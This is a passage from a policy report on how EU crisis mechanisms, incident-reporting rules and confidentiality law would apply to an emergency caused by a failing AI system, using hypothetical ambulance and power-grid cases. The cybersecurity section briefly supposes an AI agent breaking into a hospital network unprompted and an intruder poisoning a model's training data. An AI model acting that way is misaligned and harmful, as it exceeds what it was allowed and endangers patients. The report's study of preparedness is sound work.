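| COVID-19 | December 2019 according to the Council, information sharing | 2 March 2020 to 4 May 2023 |
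| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 27 February 2022, full activation | 27 February 2022, still in force |
| Hamas attacks on Israel, 7 October 2023, and the conflict that followed | 16 October 2023, monitoring | 19 October 2023, still in force |
| Foreign interference in the 2024 European elections | 24 April 2024, information sharing | None |
| Hantavirus outbreak | May 2026, information sharing | None |

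After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the French Presidency went straight to full activation within three days. Nobody had to investigate what had happened or who was responsible. After the Hamas attacks, the Spanish Presidency took nine days to open a monitoring page and three more to move to full activation.

Once an IPCR activation is in force, later Presidencies can use it. After the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Cyprus, which then held the Presidency, convened an emergency meeting on 3 March. CNA's *Emergency activation of EU's IPCR mechanism for Iran* notes that the IPCR had been active since the start of the war in Gaza. A second meeting took place on 10 March, according to *Cyprus Presidency convenes meeting on Middle East crisis* (2026). A new kind of AI failure would probably not fit any activation already in force, so the Presidency would need a new one.

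COVID-19 is a better comparison for an AI emergency, because its scale was unclear at first. The Council dates the start of information sharing to December 2019, under the Finnish Presidency. This looks too early, since the Chinese authorities did not disclose the Wuhan outbreak until 31 December. Full activation came on 2 March 2020, more than a week after Italy locked down its first towns.

Cloos (2023), in a paper for the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, writes that the activation allowed daily monitoring and a rapid exchange of information on the measures governments were taking. Governments still acted alone. Two weeks after full activation, several were reintroducing border checks, and the Commission had to issue guidelines to keep goods moving. With an activation for the faulty model, Poland might similarly learn that Belgium was switching off the ambulance software but not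 be persuaded to do the same.

The pandemic also disrupted the Council's own work. On 20 March 2020, Coreper agreed on exceptional measures so that the Council could still take decisions when most people could not meet in person. Officials relied heavily on remote communication that spring, which an AI or cyber emergency could interrupt.

### What evaluations can show

The IPCR's contribution is difficult to separate from everything else that governments and EU institutions did. In *Crisis Management Performance and the European Union*, Boin and Rhinard (2022) point out that assessments of the Union as a crisis manager vary widely with the criteria researchers choose. Their three criteria for COVID-19 are how the Union detected the threat, mobilised resources and handled public debate. The IPCR can help governments mobilise resources and agree on what to tell the public. It has little capacity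 of its own to detect a threat, because it depends on reports from governments and EU bodies.

The Council must review the arrangements within 12 months of each deactivation, using contributions from Member States, the Commission and the High Representative. These bodies also took part in the response, and may be reluctant to criticise one another. Because the deadline starts only when an activation ends, the activation for migration, which has been in full mode since November 2015, has not yet triggered a compulsory review.

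### Cyber and AI cases so far

As of October 2026, the Council's list of activations included none for a cyber incident or the failure of an AI system, and none appears to have followed by early December. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is not on the list.

AI was a factor in the activation of the IPCR before the 2024 European elections. At a meeting on 17 and 18 April, EU leaders called for cooperation against disinformation, including the kind spread with the help of AI. On 24 April, the Belgian Presidency activated the IPCR in information-sharing mode. It ended the activation on 25 June, after the elections, but monitoring continued until June 2025. Officials in this case had to compare influence campaigns in different countries, a very different task from finding out why a model has started to give dangerous answers.

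By 2018, the Council had used the IPCR to practise responding to major crises caused by cyberattacks, natural disasters and hybrid threats, which combine military and other hostile methods. Member States can choose whether to take part in IPCR exercises.

The lessons of the Cyber Europe exercise in June 2026 should help make cyber crisis management part of the Union's wider emergency planning, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). Neither the Commission nor ENISA mentions the IPCR in its account of the exercise, so it is unclear whether participants practised activating it. Ireland has since made it a priority of its Presidency to make the Blueprint work with the Union's broader crisis response, according to the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management's *Ireland EU Presidency 2026*.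 No one appears to have tested the IPCR with a scenario in which an AI model fails without an attacker.

### Recognising an AI emergency

Cyprus activated information sharing under the IPCR for the hantavirus outbreak even though the risk to the public was low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crisis protocol activated for hantavirus outbreak despite low public risk*. By that standard, late ambulances in three countries would easily justify an activation.

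The hantavirus outbreak was much easier to recognise than an AI emergency would be. Laboratories can test patients for hantavirus, and the Union has a specialist agency, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak* lists the ECDC among the bodies that exchange updates in information-sharing mode. No laboratory test can show that a stroke patient died because a model misclassified an emergency call. Health ministries in Belgium, Spain and Poland might each treat the resulting delays as a local software problem for days and would have no reason to contact the Presidency.

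The AI Office is the closest equivalent to the ECDC for AI models. But its small evaluation unit could need weeks to examine the model fully, and ministers would have to make their most urgent decisions before then.

For a cyber crisis, an ISAA report can draw on situation reports from EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network. It would have much less material to draw on if the servers ran normally but the model gave wrong answers. The section on the model would then depend on the AI Office and on how much the model's provider had told it.

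Ministers can act before they have a complete explanation. To decide on a return to manual ranking, they would mainly need to know which control rooms use the model and whether the delays began after the update. The American company should be able to give the time of its update within hours. Finding the control rooms would probably take longer, because the company and the national authorities may both lack a list of them.

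Ministers could also face the opposite problem if a company or a foreign government cut Europeans off from a model they depended on. In July 2026, the European Commission promised guidance by the end of the year on access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance is meant to set out what the Union would do if a provider or a foreign authority restricted or withdrew that access. But it concerns AI for cybersecurity, so it may do little for an ambulance service that suddenly loses the model behind its call-ranking software. Governments would probably have to work out a response at the round table, with health ministries explaining how long their services could manage without the model.

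## Civil protection when an AI incident has physical consequences

If an AI failure injures people or cuts off their power, governments can ask other countries for help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM), such as electricity or extra doctors for a hospital. The UCPM deals with the consequences of a disaster, so nobody has to establish first whether an AI system caused it.

Suppose that in January 2027 an AI system that balances the power grids of Belgium and the Netherlands forecasts demand incorrectly and overloads several transformers. Large parts of both countries lose power. Repairs will take days, but the backup generators in Belgian hospitals have only enough fuel for 24 hours.

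### How a country gets help

*Decision No 1313/2013/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which the Union has amended several times, is the legal basis of the UCPM. The mechanism covers any natural or man-made disaster, including technological ones. The decision's articles do not mention AI or cyberattacks, but the blackout would clearly qualify. Belgium could request help through the UCPM without showing that the crisis had overwhelmed it, which it would have to show to invoke the solidarity clause.

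The Belgian government would send its request to the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC). The request has to be as specific as possible, for example by asking for 30 generators powerful enough to run a hospital, with fuel for a week. The ERCC forwards it to the other countries' contact points, and each country must promptly decide whether it can help and reply with its terms and any costs. The ERCC recommends how to meet the need, and Belgium decides which offers to accept. Belgium then directs the relief work on its territory, although foreign teams stay under their own country's command. A request lapses after 90 days unless the government gives new reasons for it.

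A government can also ask for help when a disaster is imminent, and in exceptional cases it can ask other countries to station teams on its territory in advance. Belgium would have only a day's fuel left, so it would be wise to ask in the first hour.

The Decision also requires Belgium to warn without delay any country the disaster could affect, and to notify the Commission if the effects could be significant. The duty does not apply where another EU law already requires notification, so officials who had reported the blackout under the energy rules might not also tell the civil protection authorities.

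### The Pool, rescEU and who pays

Help can come from three sources:

| Source | Who decides whether to send it | What the Union pays |
|---|---|---|
| Other offers from governments | The country making the offer | Up to 75% of transport costs |
| European Civil Protection Pool | The country that committed the team or equipment | Up to 75% of operating costs, including transport |
| rescEU reserve | The Commission, in close coordination with the requesting and host countries | 75% of operating costs, or 100% for unlikely disasters with a high impact |

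The Pool consists of teams, equipment and experts that governments have voluntarily committed. Governments can still use these resources at home, and can refuse to send them abroad because of a domestic emergency. rescEU is the last resort, for disasters that national resources and the Pool cannot handle. Member States usually buy or rent its equipment and keep it on their territory, with Union funding. If two countries want the same equipment, the Commission decides who gets it. Until the end of 2027, however, rescEU also includes some national equipment that its owners can decline to send.

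The country that asks for help normally pays whatever the Union does not. If a medical team from the Pool cost €200,000 to deploy, the Union could pay up to €150,000 and Belgium would pay the rest, unless the sending country agreed to cover it. For pollution, such as a chemical spill caused by an AI system, the Union could pay the full cost of transporting help, but the government that asked for it would have to seek compensation from the polluter and repay the Union. The polluter would probably be the company running the plant, which would have to make its own claim against the AI provider to recover the money.

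The Decision requires teams to be able to leave "at very short notice" but does not give response times in hours. The Commission sets the detailed requirements. Lorries with generators from Germany or France could probably reach Belgium within a day or two of the request, which might be too late for some hospitals.

Two cases from 2026 give an idea of the scale. When wildfires in Serbia worsened in August, the Union mobilised four rescEU helicopters based in Czechia, Romania and Slovakia, and ground firefighters from Germany and Romania (European Commission, *EU sends urgent support to Serbia as wildfires intensify*, 2026). In May, the UCPM coordinated four emergency flights to bring home passengers from the ship MV Hondius (Agence Europe, 2026). In both cases, the authorities could tell fairly easily what help they needed.

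Unlike a local disaster, an AI failure could strain this system by affecting many countries at once. If grid operators in ten countries used the same software and it failed, those countries would probably keep their generators at home until they were sure their own grids were safe. The Pool would then shrink just as requests increased. The Commission could still send rescEU equipment, but it would have to choose between countries with equally urgent needs.

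### What the UCPM could supply in an AI emergency

The UCPM would be most useful once an AI failure had become a familiar kind of disaster:

| Need | Could the UCPM help? |
|---|---|
| Generators and fuel for hospitals | Yes, if governments offer them or the reserve has them |
| Doctors, nurses and field hospitals | Yes; emergency medicine is one of the priority areas for rescEU |
| Moving patients to hospitals abroad | Yes, with transport and medical teams |
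| Detecting a chemical or radioactive leak | Yes, with specialist teams |
| Staff to answer emergency calls | Rarely, because they need the local language and know the area |
| Engineers who understand the faulty model | Perhaps, as members or advisers of an expert team |
| Switching off software or restoring an old version | No |

In the ambulance case, foreign crews would do little to reduce delays for stroke patients while the software kept marking strokes as routine, because dispatchers would mostly send the extra ambulances to less urgent patients. The control rooms would first have to go back to ranking calls by hand, and neither the ERCC nor a foreign rescue team could order them to do so.

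At a country's request, the Commission can also provide access to European scientific partnerships for a targeted study of a disaster on that country's territory. Belgium might use such a study to find out which districts would lose power next. The results go to other governments only if Belgium agrees.

### Whether AI experts can be sent

Under Article 17 of the Decision, a country hit by a disaster can receive an expert team, which may give technical advice. Governments nominate the members, and the Commission selects them partly for their training and experience in UCPM missions, which few specialists in AI models are likely to have.

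The Article nevertheless allows such people to take part. The Commission can add its own staff to a team, including someone from the AI Office. It can also bring in other experts and put the team in touch with specialists elsewhere, and the text expressly mentions "sectoral expertise". A model specialist could advise the Belgian authorities on whether the grid software was likely to fail again when they restarted it. Cybersecurity experts could join in the same way, though a government dealing with a break-in would normally do better to request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

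Joining the team would not give an expert the right to inspect the model. The team works with the authorities of the country that invited it, so its experts would depend on the grid operator, the provider or the AI Office for access. Unless a government had nominated suitable experts beforehand, officials would also have to find them during the blackout.

### The Critical Infrastructure Blueprint

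The UCPM can deliver generators, but the Belgian and Dutch energy authorities would also have to agree on how to restore power and which customers to reconnect first. A second plan, the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint, could help them coordinate, though like the Cyber Blueprint it is not binding. The Council adopted it after the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines exposed weaknesses in the Union's joint response.

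The plan covers essential services in 11 sectors, including energy and health. It applies only if the country where the infrastructure is located agrees, and the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation of 25 June 2024 on a blueprint* (2024) gives three situations in which governments should use it:

- At least six affected Member States judge that an incident is significantly disrupting essential services.
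- The incident significantly disrupts the services of a "critical entity of particular European significance", a company or other body that serves at least six Member States.
- The incident significantly disrupts services in at least two Member States, and the Council Presidency considers a coordinated response necessary. The affected countries must agree, and the Presidency consults the Commission.

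The blackout would meet only the last test, so Belgium and the Netherlands would have to persuade the Lithuanian Presidency. They should have a strong case, because the criteria for a significant disruption include the number of users, how long it lasts and whether people have an alternative.

National authorities would then tell the Presidency and the Commission what they knew about the cause, the damage and the effects on other countries. The Commission would convene the Critical Entities Resilience Group, where national officials responsible for critical infrastructure meet, and write a report from their information. A Council working party would look for gaps in the response. Countries could ask each other, the Commission or EU agencies for technical support, but they would still request generators through the UCPM.

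The plan covers only the response to an incident, while other rules cover preparation and recovery. The plan does not name the AI Office, but its list of participants includes any Commission department with relevant expertise.

### When a failure is both digital and physical

The Council's Cyber Blueprint describes the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint as covering "non-cyber physical resilience". The grid software failure does not fit neatly into either the cyber or the non-cyber category, because it is a software problem but may not count as a cybersecurity incident. The Critical Infrastructure Blueprint is the better fit because it takes an all-hazards approach and its three tests depend on the loss of services. Energy officials could therefore start work before others had agreed on the cause.

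If criminals had broken into the grid software and manipulated it, governments should use both plans. The CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe would deal with the intrusion, and the energy authorities with the damaged transformers. The Commission and the Presidency would give EU-CyCLONe any information relevant to the cyberattack. The Commission's departments for home affairs and digital policy could propose a joint meeting of the Critical Entities Resilience Group and both cyber networks, if the chairs agreed. The AI Office is part of the digital policy department, so it should at least hear about such a meeting.

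No single body would be in charge of the combined response. The Council's working parties are supposed to decide which body or mechanism can contribute most and to prevent duplicate work. That suits a crisis lasting weeks, but on the first night, with hospitals running out of fuel, Belgium would have to send its request to the ERCC without waiting for them. If the Presidency activated the IPCR, political coordination would move there, along with information gathered under both plans.

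The Council asked the Commission to organise an exercise with physical and cyber elements by 26 December 2026. It is unclear whether Cyber Europe 2026 was meant to fulfil this request.

### The planned civil protection law and its crisis hub

The Union is revising the law behind the UCPM. In March 2025, the Commission and the High Representative adopted the Preparedness Union Strategy, which calls for governments and society to prepare for all hazards together. The revision is one of the strategy's 30 key actions, according to the Council of the EU's *Rapport de la présidence sur l'état d'avancement des travaux* (2026), a progress report by the Cypriot Presidency. The Commission proposed the new law, which would combine civil protection and health emergencies, on 16 July 2025. It would replace the current Decision from 1 January 2028, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Union Civil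 Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness* (2026).

The main new feature for an AI emergency is a Crisis Coordination Hub, which would build on the ERCC. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness*, describes the hub as a way to help governments anticipate and manage the consequences of crises across all sectors. Each Member State would name a contact point. The hub could be valuable if one model failed in hospitals and power grids at the same time, because health and energy officials might otherwise each see only part of the problem.

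Governments worried about how the hub would relate to the ERCC and whether it would duplicate existing crisis bodies. They also wanted a say in its tasks and wanted safeguards for the sensitive data it would collect. The Cypriot Presidency, which received more than 2,500 comments and drafting suggestions on the law as a whole, revised the text to keep the ERCC's central role and to involve the Member States and the Council more.

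The concern about duplication is reasonable, since the Commission already has ARGUS and the Council has the IPCR. Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner for crisis management, told members of the European Parliament that the crises of the past five years had shown the limits of the current systems (EU Reporter, *EU Civil Protection Mechanism*, 2025). Neither ARGUS nor the IPCR has a permanent staff who plan for crises in every sector, so the hub could add something by doing that work, though it would add little if it only collected the same reports again.

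The Presidency also wanted the UCPM to cover every natural and man-made risk but stay focused on managing consequences. Under that approach, the hub could help Belgium plan for a long blackout, but others would still have to find the fault in the grid software.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the budget. The Commission proposed €10.675 billion for 2028–2034, and the Presidency's draft of June 2026 cut this to €10.241 billion. According to Agence Europe, the European Court of Auditors criticised a lack of transparency in the budget, which would double from €5.3 billion for the same fields in the previous period. The auditors also wanted health spending to be more clearly separated and coordination to be stronger (EU Reporter, *EU auditors urge clearer separation of health spending*, 2026).

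Parliament adopted its position on 12 November 2026. It wants €12.42 billion, with 40% for civil protection, 40% for health emergencies and 20% in reserve for either (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*, 2026). Fixed shares would partly provide the boundaries that the auditors asked for. Member States agreed on a partial position on 20 November (Council of the EU, *MFF 2028-2034*, 2026). The amount will depend on the negotiations over the Union's next long-term budget (Bonini, *Protezione civile europea, Consiglio UE vuole bilancio pluriennale per renderla "più forte"*, 2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the hub would not exist in time for a blackout in January 2027.

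The key issues listed in the Cypriot Presidency's report include rescEU, national security and cooperation with the armed forces, but not AI. Governments can raise AI without waiting for the new law, because the current Decision requires them to send the Commission a summary of their main disaster risks every three years. The next summary is due by 31 December 2026. If a government listed the failure of a widely used AI model as a key cross-border risk, it would have to describe its priority measures for preventing and preparing for such a failure. The Commission's proposal would lengthen the interval between summaries to as much as five years, which is a long time for a risk that changes as quickly as AI.

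## Where AI incident reports meet the crisis networks

Crisis officials need to hear of an AI failure while it is happening, even if governments already list such failures among their disaster risks. Under the AI Act, incident reports go to regulators, while each crisis mechanism has its own trigger. No EU law specifically requires an AI regulator to pass an incident report to a crisis network, although officials have several ways to do so.

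### What triggers each mechanism

| Mechanism | Harm required | Countries | Who decides | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act report on a high-risk system (Article 73) | One of the four listed harms | One | The provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | Binding, in practice from December 2027 |
| AI Act report on a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The same four; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | One | The provider | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Duty binding, Code voluntary |
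| NIS2 notice | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage, actual or possible | One | The affected company | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Binding through national law |
| EU-CyCLONe activation | A large-scale cybersecurity incident, or signs of one | Two, or one that cannot cope | The network | None | Tasks binding, Cyber Blueprint not |
| IPCR activation | Wide-ranging impact or political significance | No minimum | Usually the Council Presidency | None | Binding decision, but no power to give orders |
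| UCPM request | A disaster, or an imminent one | One | The affected country | None | Binding decision; most help is voluntary |

Every fixed deadline in the table applies to a company, which reports to a regulator or a CSIRT. The three mechanisms that bring governments together have no deadline for starting.

The decisions also fall to people in very different jobs. In the ambulance case, a lawyer at the software company might decide whether to file an AI Act report, a security manager at an ambulance service whether to warn a CSIRT, and a diplomat whether to activate the IPCR. Each could reasonably wait for another to act.

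Cyber authorities will often hear about an AI incident before the AI authorities do. Suppose the ambulance services' call-ranking software crashes in Belgium, Spain and Poland on the morning of 1 March 2028, when the AI Act's reporting duty will apply, and a patient dies as a result. If national law treats the ambulance services as essential or important entities, they must warn their CSIRTs by the next morning. The software company has until 11 March to report to the AI authorities. Under the draft guidance, the ambulance services should also tell the AI authorities within a day of connecting the death with the AI system.

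### Harm that has happened and harm that could happen

The difference between actual and possible harm matters most when there is still time to prevent a disaster. Suppose an AI system wrongly disconnects a substation, and engineers restore power after a minute. Under NIS2, the grid operator must notify its CSIRT if the event could have caused severe disruption. The AI Act requires no incident report, because nobody was hurt and the disruption was neither serious nor irreversible. If the engineers had blocked the command before it took effect, the event would have been a near miss, which companies can report voluntarily under NIS2.

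*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. One alert concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done limited damage but could have done far more. The paper concludes that all four kinds of serious incident in the AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. This conclusion rests on the researchers' reading of the law, because they tested their own criteria and not the Act's, but the Act's wording supports it.

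Other duties in the Act apply before anyone is hurt. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the market surveillance authority. Deployers have a similar duty, and both duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. However, Article 73 requires the authority to notify the European Commission immediately only of serious incidents, so an early warning could stay in one country. The Act's definition of a widespread infringement also includes likely harm, but under the Commission's draft guidance such an infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

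A software fault that causes small harms in many places could also go unnoticed. Each control room might see a few late ambulances and have no reason to blame the software. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU financial rules require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, but the AI Act has no such rule. ENISA helps the CSIRTs network combine national reports, which could reveal a pattern, but only if the control rooms report the delays as cybersecurity incidents.

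### Two answers for critical infrastructure

The draft guidance contradicts itself about AI in critical infrastructure, where a failure is especially likely to need a joint response. One passage treats a severe, irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it. This also applies when the provider learns that a customer has made the NIS2 report. A later passage limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights for systems used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, because companies in these sectors already report disruptions under other laws.

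Suppose the overload in the Belgian and Dutch blackout destroyed transformers that would take months to replace. The draft lists the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available as a sign of irreversible disruption. Under the first passage, the company that made the grid software would have two days to report the blackout, and should send an initial report if unsure whether the damage was irreversible. Under the later passage, it would not have to report the blackout.

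Article 73(9), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports an answer between the two. Its exception covers only providers that are themselves subject to an equivalent reporting duty, and many software suppliers are not. The later passage seems to go further than the law allows, and the Commission could correct it in the final guidance. Otherwise, energy and cyber authorities may hold the only official reports of an AI failure that cuts power to two countries.

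### Whether an AI failure is a cybersecurity incident

The cyber networks will become involved only if they consider the failure to be within their remit. The Cyber Blueprint of the Council of the European Union uses the NIS2 definition of an incident, which covers a crash because it compromises a service's availability. Wrong answers from an AI system count as an incident only if they compromise the "integrity" of data or services.

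On a narrow reading, integrity means that nobody has changed data or a system without permission. On a broad reading, a service also loses its integrity when it stops doing its job correctly. The two readings give these results:

| Event | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An update crashes the call-ranking software | Incident | Incident |
| An intruder alters the model's training data so that it misjudges strokes | Incident | Incident |
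| An AI agent breaks into a hospital network without being told to | Incident | Incident |
| The provider's own faulty update makes the software misjudge strokes | No incident | Incident |
| The software has misjudged one rare type of stroke since its release | No incident | Doubtful, because no event changed the service |
| A chatbot that is working as designed gives dangerous medical advice | No incident | Probably no incident |

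The text supports the broad reading, since it protects services as well as data and mentions neither an attacker nor permission. NIS2 also requires companies to protect themselves against system failures and human error. But information security specialists normally use "integrity" in the narrow sense. The EU's law on medical devices, which the draft guidance quotes beside NIS2, expressly counts any deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. This suggests that legislators would have mentioned poor performance in NIS2 if they had meant to cover it.

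The narrow reading is probably closer to what the drafters of NIS2 meant, and cyber officials are likely to prefer it because their methods are built for intrusions and outages. A CSIRT could still justify treating the misjudged strokes as a possible incident until it had ruled out tampering, because in the first hours nobody would know whether the provider had made a mistake or an intruder had tampered with the model. After that, it might well withdraw just as health ministries were starting to ask for help.

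*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that cybersecurity frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators will struggle with autonomous systems. Its main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million access credentials. The leak easily fits the Blueprint's definition because it compromised confidential data. Investigators would then have difficulty finding out who was responsible, because about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts.

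Losing access to a model can also be an incident. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. If a European hospital service stopped working for this reason, its availability would be compromised, and the definition of an incident does not restrict the cause. CSIRTs could record the outage and help assess its effects, but they could not restore access to the model.

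### Who can pass information to whom

EU law treats the possible handovers differently:

| From | To | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | National cyber authority | No specific duty; a general duty to cooperate may apply |
| AI Office | EU-CyCLONe | Recommended, but not required |
| AI Office | ERCC | No specific rule; possible inside the Commission |
| AI Office | ISAA reports | Possible; the Commission helps write the reports but no rule names the AI Office |
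| National AI authority | ISAA reports | Possible through its government, which must try to contribute |

#### Between national authorities

NIS2 requires each Member State to ensure, as far as possible, that its cybersecurity authorities cooperate with a list of other authorities, including the police and data protection authorities. The list does not name AI authorities, but it ends with authorities under other "sector-specific" EU laws. Lawyers could disagree about whether the AI Act is such a law, since it applies to almost every sector. A government can settle the matter in national law or by making the same agency responsible for both cybersecurity and AI.

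Other handovers have a clearer basis. CSIRTs must pass reports from critical infrastructure operators to the authorities responsible for that infrastructure. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that supervises a bank should tell the European Central Bank without delay about anything relevant to the bank's supervision. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union also required market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights to assist each other, including by exchanging information, but did not add a similar duty for CSIRTs.

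In the ambulance case, the Polish AI authority would therefore not have to tell the Polish CSIRT about the software company's report. The CSIRT, in turn, might not tell the AI authority about a crash reported by an ambulance service if CSIRT officials did not realise that the software used AI.

#### From the AI Office to EU-CyCLONe

The Blueprint says that EU-CyCLONe should receive operational cybersecurity information from individual sectors and work with other Union bodies through the Commission. The AI Office could use that route to report an AI agent attacking hospitals. It is less clear whether a report that a model misjudges strokes would count as cybersecurity information.

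The Commission is tasked with keeping EU-CyCLONe in touch with other crisis mechanisms, but this helps little here because the Blueprint's list of mechanisms does not include incident reporting under the AI Act. An AI Office official who wanted to alert the network would probably start by finding out from colleagues who represents the Commission in it.

#### From the AI Office to the ERCC

The AI Office and the ERCC both belong to the Commission, so a telephone call would be enough to pass on a warning, but neither the AI Act nor the civil protection decision requires the AI Office to make one. ARGUS also gives Commission departments a formal way to alert each other. Even a vague warning would be useful to the ERCC. For example, if it learned that the same grid software was running in six more countries, it could ask those countries how many generators they could spare.

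The ERCC deals with national civil protection authorities every day, so information that reaches it may soon leave the Commission. The AI Office would have to make clear which parts of a warning the ERCC could pass on.

#### Into ISAA reports

Work on ISAA reports starts only after the Presidency or the EU administrations have activated the IPCR, so the reports cannot provide the first warning. Once work begins, the AI Office can contribute like any other Commission department. The Blueprint states that EU-CyCLONe's situation reports "may inform" ISAA reports, but it has no equivalent provision for AI incident reports.

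National AI authorities are less closely connected to the crisis networks. Under the Blueprint, national crisis managers should collect information from cyber authorities and sectoral crisis mechanisms if the IPCR is activated. A crisis manager who followed this advice exactly might never contact the AI authority, even if that authority had held the software company's report for a week.

### What confidentiality rules allow

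Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect what they learn from companies, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects investigations and national security. Information that providers submit about models with systemic risk receives the same protection.

These rules do not prevent warnings, because Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It creates no new ones, so an official still needs a legal basis from elsewhere, and there is little basis for warning a cyber network. In most cases, crisis managers would not need trade secrets. They would want to know which product and version had failed, where hospitals used it and whether it was safe to switch off.

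The Digital Omnibus added a stricter rule in Article 75a(8). Information that the AI Office obtains by using its new powers to question or inspect a company about an AI system "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". A company could argue that this excludes crisis management, because the subjects listed at the start of the Act include market surveillance and enforcement but not crisis response (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

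The Commission would have a good case for a short warning to hospitals, because it would directly serve one of the Act's aims, a high level of protection for health and safety. Giving EU-CyCLONe the whole investigation file would be much harder to justify. The restriction also does not cover incident reports, which providers send under other articles, so the AI Office could pass on the essential facts from a report even if it had to be more careful with what its inspectors found later.

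The legal risk of a brief factual warning therefore seems low. The greater danger is delay, since an official who receives a report on a Friday evening may want a lawyer's opinion before sending anything outside the Office. The provider can remove most of the doubt by agreeing to the warning or by sending it to the CSIRTs itself.

Confidentiality can also stop information from reaching the AI regulators. Cybersecurity specialists label sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, an informal system that the Blueprint recommends taking into account. "Red" information is for the named recipients only, and "amber" information may be shared on a need-to-know basis within the recipient's organisation and with its clients. If a company gave the Dutch CSIRT an amber report about a compromised model, the CSIRT would normally ask the company before sharing it with the AI authority.

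#### National security

Under NIS2, a Member State does not have to supply information if disclosure would harm its essential interests in national security, public security or defence. This exception is separate from the AI Act's exclusion of systems used only for military or security purposes. The NIS2 exception can cover information about an ordinary commercial product if, for example, a government suspects a foreign state has tampered with it.

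Suppose Spanish intelligence officers discovered that a foreign service had altered the model behind the ambulance software. Spain might tell a few trusted governments but not the AI Office. The Office would then ask the American company about a faulty update instead of an intruder. Spain could reduce the damage by sharing an instruction, such as to stop using a particular version, without explaining how it learned of the tampering.

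When police or border authorities use certain high-risk AI systems, regulators must consult both those authorities and the national authority that supplied the information before disclosing any of it that would endanger public or national security.

### Who would lead

EU law does not put any one body in charge of responding to an emergency caused by AI. Regulators, the cyber networks, national emergency services and the Council each have a role, and these roles fit together well enough when they all agree on what kind of event it is.

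#### The case for relying on the Commission

The Commission already has a role in almost every part of the system, and no other body could see the provider's report, the hospitals' problems and the requests for generators at the same time. It contains the AI Office, receives national notifications of serious incidents, sits in EU-CyCLONe, is an observer in the CSIRTs network and runs the ERCC. It also helps write ISAA reports, and the Presidency normally consults it before activating the IPCR.

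A new procedure could also make matters worse. The Blueprint warns against creating structures in individual sectors that duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work. In an emergency, officials who already know each other may solve a problem faster by telephone than through a formal procedure. The department that houses the AI Office also deals with cybersecurity, so some of these relationships should already exist. ENISA has a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum, where its staff can get to know people who work on AI, although the forum has no role in handling incidents.

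#### The case against relying on informal contacts

The Commission's many seats are of little use if the only person in the AI Office who knows whom to call at the ERCC has changed jobs or is off duty. Newcomers would have the most trouble. The AI Office has been enforcing the rules on models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to develop habits that could replace written instructions.

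For other bodies, the Blueprint asks for formal arrangements rather than relying on informal contacts. It calls for contact points between the CSIRTs network and Europol and between the EU and NATO, and for an up-to-date list of the officials in EU-CyCLONe. These organisations had worked together for years, so if they need written contacts, the AI Office needs them more.

The draft guidance on Article 73 is even less developed on this point. Its section on what the Commission should do with national notifications consists of one unfinished line: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The line mentions other market surveillance authorities but no crisis body. The Commission may have unpublished internal instructions, but national authorities and companies cannot use them for planning.

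An AI emergency could also hit the Commission itself while it is coordinating the response. The Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool, and the Commission temporarily took several applications offline. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) puts the disruption at around ten days. It is unclear whether the AI Office or the ERCC lost any systems. The Commission contacted CERT-EU about the attack. CERT-EU also supports the Commission in EU-CyCLONe, so in a wider crisis the same specialists might have to protect the Commission and advise the network at the same time.

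#### The likely leader in practice

The case against relying on informal contacts is stronger than the case for it, because the Commission's many roles help only if its departments know when to contact each other. The Commission is still the best body to connect regulators with crisis managers, but it is less suited to leading the response, because it cannot direct national emergency services and may later have to fine the AI provider whose cooperation it needs.

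EU-CyCLONe would probably take the operational lead on an attack by an AI agent within a day, as it would for any other large cyberattack. But if the cyber networks decided that the case of the misjudged strokes was not a cybersecurity incident, no standing operational network would clearly be responsible for it. Health ministries and the AI Office would then each handle their own part until somebody persuaded the Presidency to use the IPCR.

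## What happened after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

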